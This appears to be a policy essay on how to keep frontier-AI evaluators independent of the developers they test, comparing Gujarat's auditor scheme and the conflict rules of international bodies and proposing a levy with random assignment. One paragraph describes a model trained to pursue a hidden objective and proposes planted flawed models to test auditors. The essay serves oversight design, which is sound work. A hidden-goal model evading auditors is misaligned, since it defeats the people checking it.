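Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to factories across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditors, and factories pay a fixed fee. India's national rules of 2025 are weaker. They provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can still hire auditors for their own compliance. The rules forbid other ties between auditors and the companies they audit, but do not address the conflict of interest that payment creates.

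### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment and pooled pay would be the easiest parts to copy, because they don't depend on what the evaluator measures. The rechecks and the bonus would be harder to copy. Gujarat's limit for particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a second reading could show whether the first was wrong. AI evaluators have no comparable number for how much a model would help someone build a weapon, and two honest teams could disagree about it.

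An AI body could partly solve this problem by planting flaws in some of the models its evaluators check. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, failed. A body could mix similar models into its evaluators' normal work and pay bonuses to those who reported the flaws. This would test honesty as well as skill, provided the evaluators couldn't tell which models were planted.

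Random choice also works less well in a small market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of organisations can test frontier models in depth. A newly assigned team would need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex fields, but longer assignments give evaluators and developers more time to become friends.

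The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could have a factory's electricity cut off, whereas an international AI body would depend on national governments to act on its reports. Without the threat of enforcement, more honest evaluations might not make the models any safer.

### Conflict rules in international bodies

International bodies differ widely in how close they let companies get to decisions.

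| Body | Can a company's employee help decide? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | No, but companies can give evidence | A register of the outside organisations it works with |
| Tobacco convention | Governments should keep tobacco employees off policy bodies and delegations | Governments should publish their contacts with the industry |
| IPCC | Yes, as an author, if the IPCC accepts the person's declared interests | Authors' names and institutions, but usually not their declarations |
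| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Yes, if a government puts the person in its delegation | Delegates' names, but not always who pays them |
| EU scientific panel on AI | No, if the company provides AI | Every member's CV and declaration of interests |

#### The World Health Organization

The WHO's rules are among the most detailed. Its *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) bars it from all dealings with the tobacco and arms industries and from taking staff on loan from companies. The WHO can accept company money for some purposes, but not for setting policies, norms and standards, or if a programme would come to depend on the money. Companies can answer questions at hearings but have no part in decisions.

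The WHO has not always followed these rules closely. *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes* (Leung and Casswell, 2021) examined two online consultations on alcohol policy. Groups with known links to the tobacco industry took part in both, despite the ban. In the second, 63 submissions came from organisations linked to the alcohol industry and 22 from governments and intergovernmental bodies. The WHO published respondents' declared interests for the first consultation but not the second. Leung and Casswell used only public documents, so they could have missed internal checks, and they did not show that the industry changed the WHO's policy. But an evaluation commissioned by the WHO found in 2019 that the organisation's efforts to apply the framework were fragmented and short of resources.

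WHO's need for money may explain some of this leniency. *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest* (Rodwin, 2020) links the organisation's approach to its search for funds after member states cut their contributions.

#### The tobacco convention

Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco convention requires governments to protect their health policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry" (quoted in Dela Rosa, 2025, *Integrating Tobacco Industry Monitoring into National Tobacco Control Monitoring*). Guidelines from 2008 recommend that officials meet the industry only when necessary and refuse its gifts and partnerships.

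Campaign groups score how well governments protect policy from tobacco industry interference. Of the 90 countries scored in both 2023 and 2025, 46 did worse and 34 did better, according to *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate*. PHCC reports that New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd. Its treaty duties had not changed, but it had a new government, which repealed some of the world's strictest smoking laws. The scorers oppose the tobacco industry and may judge governments harshly, but New Zealand's fall suggests that a good rule works only while politicians want to apply it.

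AI governance could not fully copy Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, because evaluators can't test an unreleased model without its developer's help, whereas health officials can write a tobacco tax without Philip Morris.

#### Climate and shipping

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, a year after an independent review criticised it for having none. The review was set up after the IPCC wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Authors and officials now declare their interests, and the IPCC can ask them to give up either the conflicting interest or their role. It can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique, but must then disclose the conflict.

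The IPCC's policy treats strong opinions separately from conflicts of interest and relies on teams with mixed views to balance them. It doesn't exclude people just because they work for an energy company, and an ExxonMobil scientist was a lead author on a chapter of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Since most declarations are confidential, outsiders can't tell how strictly the IPCC applies the policy.

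The IMO, the UN agency for shipping, lets governments choose their own delegates. In 2017 the research group InfluenceMap found that 31 percent of countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environmental committee had sent people with direct business interests. Such delegates speak for a state, so their influence is harder to see than a lobbyist's. An AI body that let governments send anyone could have a Google employee in one delegation and a Mistral employee in another.

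Even at the IMO, the evidence of capture is mixed. In October 2025 members were due to adopt a charge on ships' emissions, but voted 57 to 49 to postpone it for a year. The main shipowners' association had supported the charge. The US government opposed it and threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that voted for it.

#### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel on general-purpose AI is the closest existing precedent for an AI body. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and individual members may evaluate models for the office.

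The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the EU's scientific panel from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year terms. The UN Panel's members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft would be ineligible under this rule. Members of the EU panel must also declare the relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes the declarations and considers conflicts when it assigns work. The UN Panel does not publish its members' declarations.

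The regulation doesn't expressly ban panel members from owning shares in a provider or having recently worked for one, but they have to declare anything that could compromise them. It also gives the panel limited access to information. A request to a developer needs the support of a third of the members (20 people), and the AI Office can still refuse to send it. The panel's six-month record is too short to show whether these rules work.

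### Safeguards for individual evaluators

The hypothetical engineer who kept her OpenAI shares when she joined a government institute shows what each safeguard can do.

*Disclosure* is the least burdensome safeguard, and the others depend on it, because an institution can't ask an official to sell shares it doesn't know about. But it can make bias worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this incentive, and the volunteers didn't correct for it enough. In 2014, however, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose to avoid a conflict did so more often when they would otherwise have to disclose it. Disclosure is therefore most useful before an appointment,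 while a candidate can still give up the interest.

*Recusal* would keep the engineer away from OpenAI's models, but she could also make money by failing a Google model, since that would help OpenAI. She might therefore have to sit out tests of every major competitor's models, which would leave her with little to do. Recusal suits a large panel on which a few members have narrow conflicts, but it would work badly in an institute where half the staff came from the same three companies.

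*Divestment* solves this problem by making her sell the shares. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, though, because the company often controls when employees can sell and who can buy. The institute would have to wait for a sale or give her other work until then. She would also give up any future gains, which could be worth far more than a public salary. US law reduces the financial burden a little by letting federal officials postpone the tax on assets they have to sell. Selling would not affect her friendships at OpenAI or her chances of returning to work there.

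*Cooling-off periods* make officials wait before they join a company they have judged. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness demonstrated their skill. A waiting period could discourage both the favours and the toughness.

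Making departing evaluators wait before they join the industry is expensive in AI, where their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Paying ten of them $200,000 each to wait a year would cost an institute $2 million. Without that pay, only people with savings could afford the job. Barring evaluators only from developers whose models they had recently tested would cost less than barring them from the whole industry.

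### Safeguards for the institution

Rules for individuals don't help much if the developer still pays the institution or decides what it can see. A *compulsory levy* replaces gifts with a charge that a developer must keep paying even after a bad report. The WHO has a similar scheme for influenza, which expects companies that use its network of flu laboratories to contribute a total of about $28 million a year. That was half the network's estimated running costs when governments agreed the scheme in 2011. The WHO's framework makes an exception for pooled funds of this kind.

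A levy can still give companies influence if they negotiate its terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets about two-thirds of its budget for human drugs from industry fees, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. In return for the fees, the FDA promised to meet deadlines for its reviews. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. An AI levy should follow a formula set by law, with no promises to developers about the speed of reviews.

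Having the body *assign evaluators* stops developers from shopping for a lenient one, but industries strongly resist this. Rating agencies had given top marks to bad mortgage investments in the financial crisis, so the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some of these products. Congress replaced the plan with a study in the final 2010 law, and the financial regulator never adopted the plan. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, audited companies hired their own auditors.

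*Legal rights of access* would stop a developer from punishing a critical evaluator by shutting it out. METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on the company's consent, and in Anthropic's experiment with the hidden objective, the only team that failed had the least access. Access rights would also increase the risk of leaks and require secure facilities.

### How a levy and random assignment would work together

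A developer has a hold over its evaluator when it can choose the evaluator, stop the payments, refuse access or control the report. Removing only one of these powers leaves it with the others, so the safeguards would need to work as a sequence:

1. The states that host developers require each one to pay a fixed share of its revenue to the AI body every year.
2. Before a test, the body removes teams with ties to the developer from its list and picks one of the others at random.
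3. The body pays the team a fixed fee, whatever the team finds.
4. National law requires the developer to give the team the models and documents it needs.
5. The team reports to the body. The developer can comment and ask for security redactions, but the body decides what to publish.
6. A second team repeats one test in five. The body uses these rechecks and its planted flaws to decide which teams get more work.

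Suppose a team finds that a new OpenAI model helps people break into hospital networks. OpenAI had no power to choose a more lenient team, and it can't cut the team's fee, delete the finding or stop the team from testing its next model. The team's future income depends on how accurate the body judges its work to be, so hiding the problem would be riskier for the team than reporting it.

The cost would be modest for the largest companies. If the body ran 20 tests a year at $5 million each and repeated four of them, it would spend $120 million. Six developers with revenues of $20 billion each could cover this with a levy of 0.1 percent. Each would pay $20 million a year, while Anthropic's partnership with Accenture should cost Anthropic about $200 million a year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay $50,000, which partly answers the complaint that audits overburden small companies.

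This system would not remove every conflict. Evaluators could still hope for a job at OpenAI, so the body would need cooling-off periods too. If only six teams were qualified and three had ties to OpenAI, the company would know its evaluator had to be one of the other three and could build good relations with all of them. The body would also become every team's most important customer. If governments with national champions controlled its budget, they could put the same pressure on evaluators that developers do now.

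The system also depends on the host states' laws at the first and fourth steps. Without the United States, the EU could require developers to pay and provide access as a condition of selling in its market, but the system would not cover models they never sold there.

### Would strict rules exclude the experts a body needs?

Critics argue that strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, since most of them have worked for a developer. The FDA had a similar problem with its outside advisers. In 2007 Congress limited how many advisers with conflicts the agency could use, but it removed the limit in 2012 after complaints that the rules made it too hard to fill seats. The EU found 60 experts for its panel without using current employees of AI providers, but not everyone who advises on rules needs to be able to test a frontier model.

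Strict rules could also favour rich states. The UK can offer an engineer a decent salary, pay for a waiting period and find a replacement when someone has to stand aside. Malawi might have two qualified people, one of whom consults for Microsoft because the university pays too little. Barring people with such ties would halve Malawi's pool of experts and hardly affect the UK's.

Experts with conflicts of interest can give evidence without making the decision. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which is part of the WHO, judges whether something causes cancer, it can invite specialists who have important knowledge and a conflict of interest. They answer questions, but they don't write the sections that interpret the cancer data or take part in the final judgement. The EU panel can also hold public hearings with outside groups. In an AI body, a Google engineer could explain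 how a model's safeguards work, then leave the room before the evaluators decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

Hearing an engineer with a conflict of interest as a witness, then excluding them from the decision, works only if the remaining members can tell when the engineer is wrong or has left something out. Otherwise the engineer makes the decision in practice, and the body has only hidden the conflict. The body therefore needs some independent experts of its own, and poorer countries need them as much as rich ones do.

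The tobacco scores are some evidence that poorer countries can apply strict rules. Botswana and Ethiopia were among the six best performers in 2025, alongside Finland and the Netherlands, according to BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025). But questioning a Google engineer requires technical staff, unlike refusing a cigarette company's donation. The levy could pay for these staff. Employing five evaluators in each of the 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives would cost a total of $59 million a year, which would raise the levy in the example from 0.1 to about 0.15 percent of revenue.
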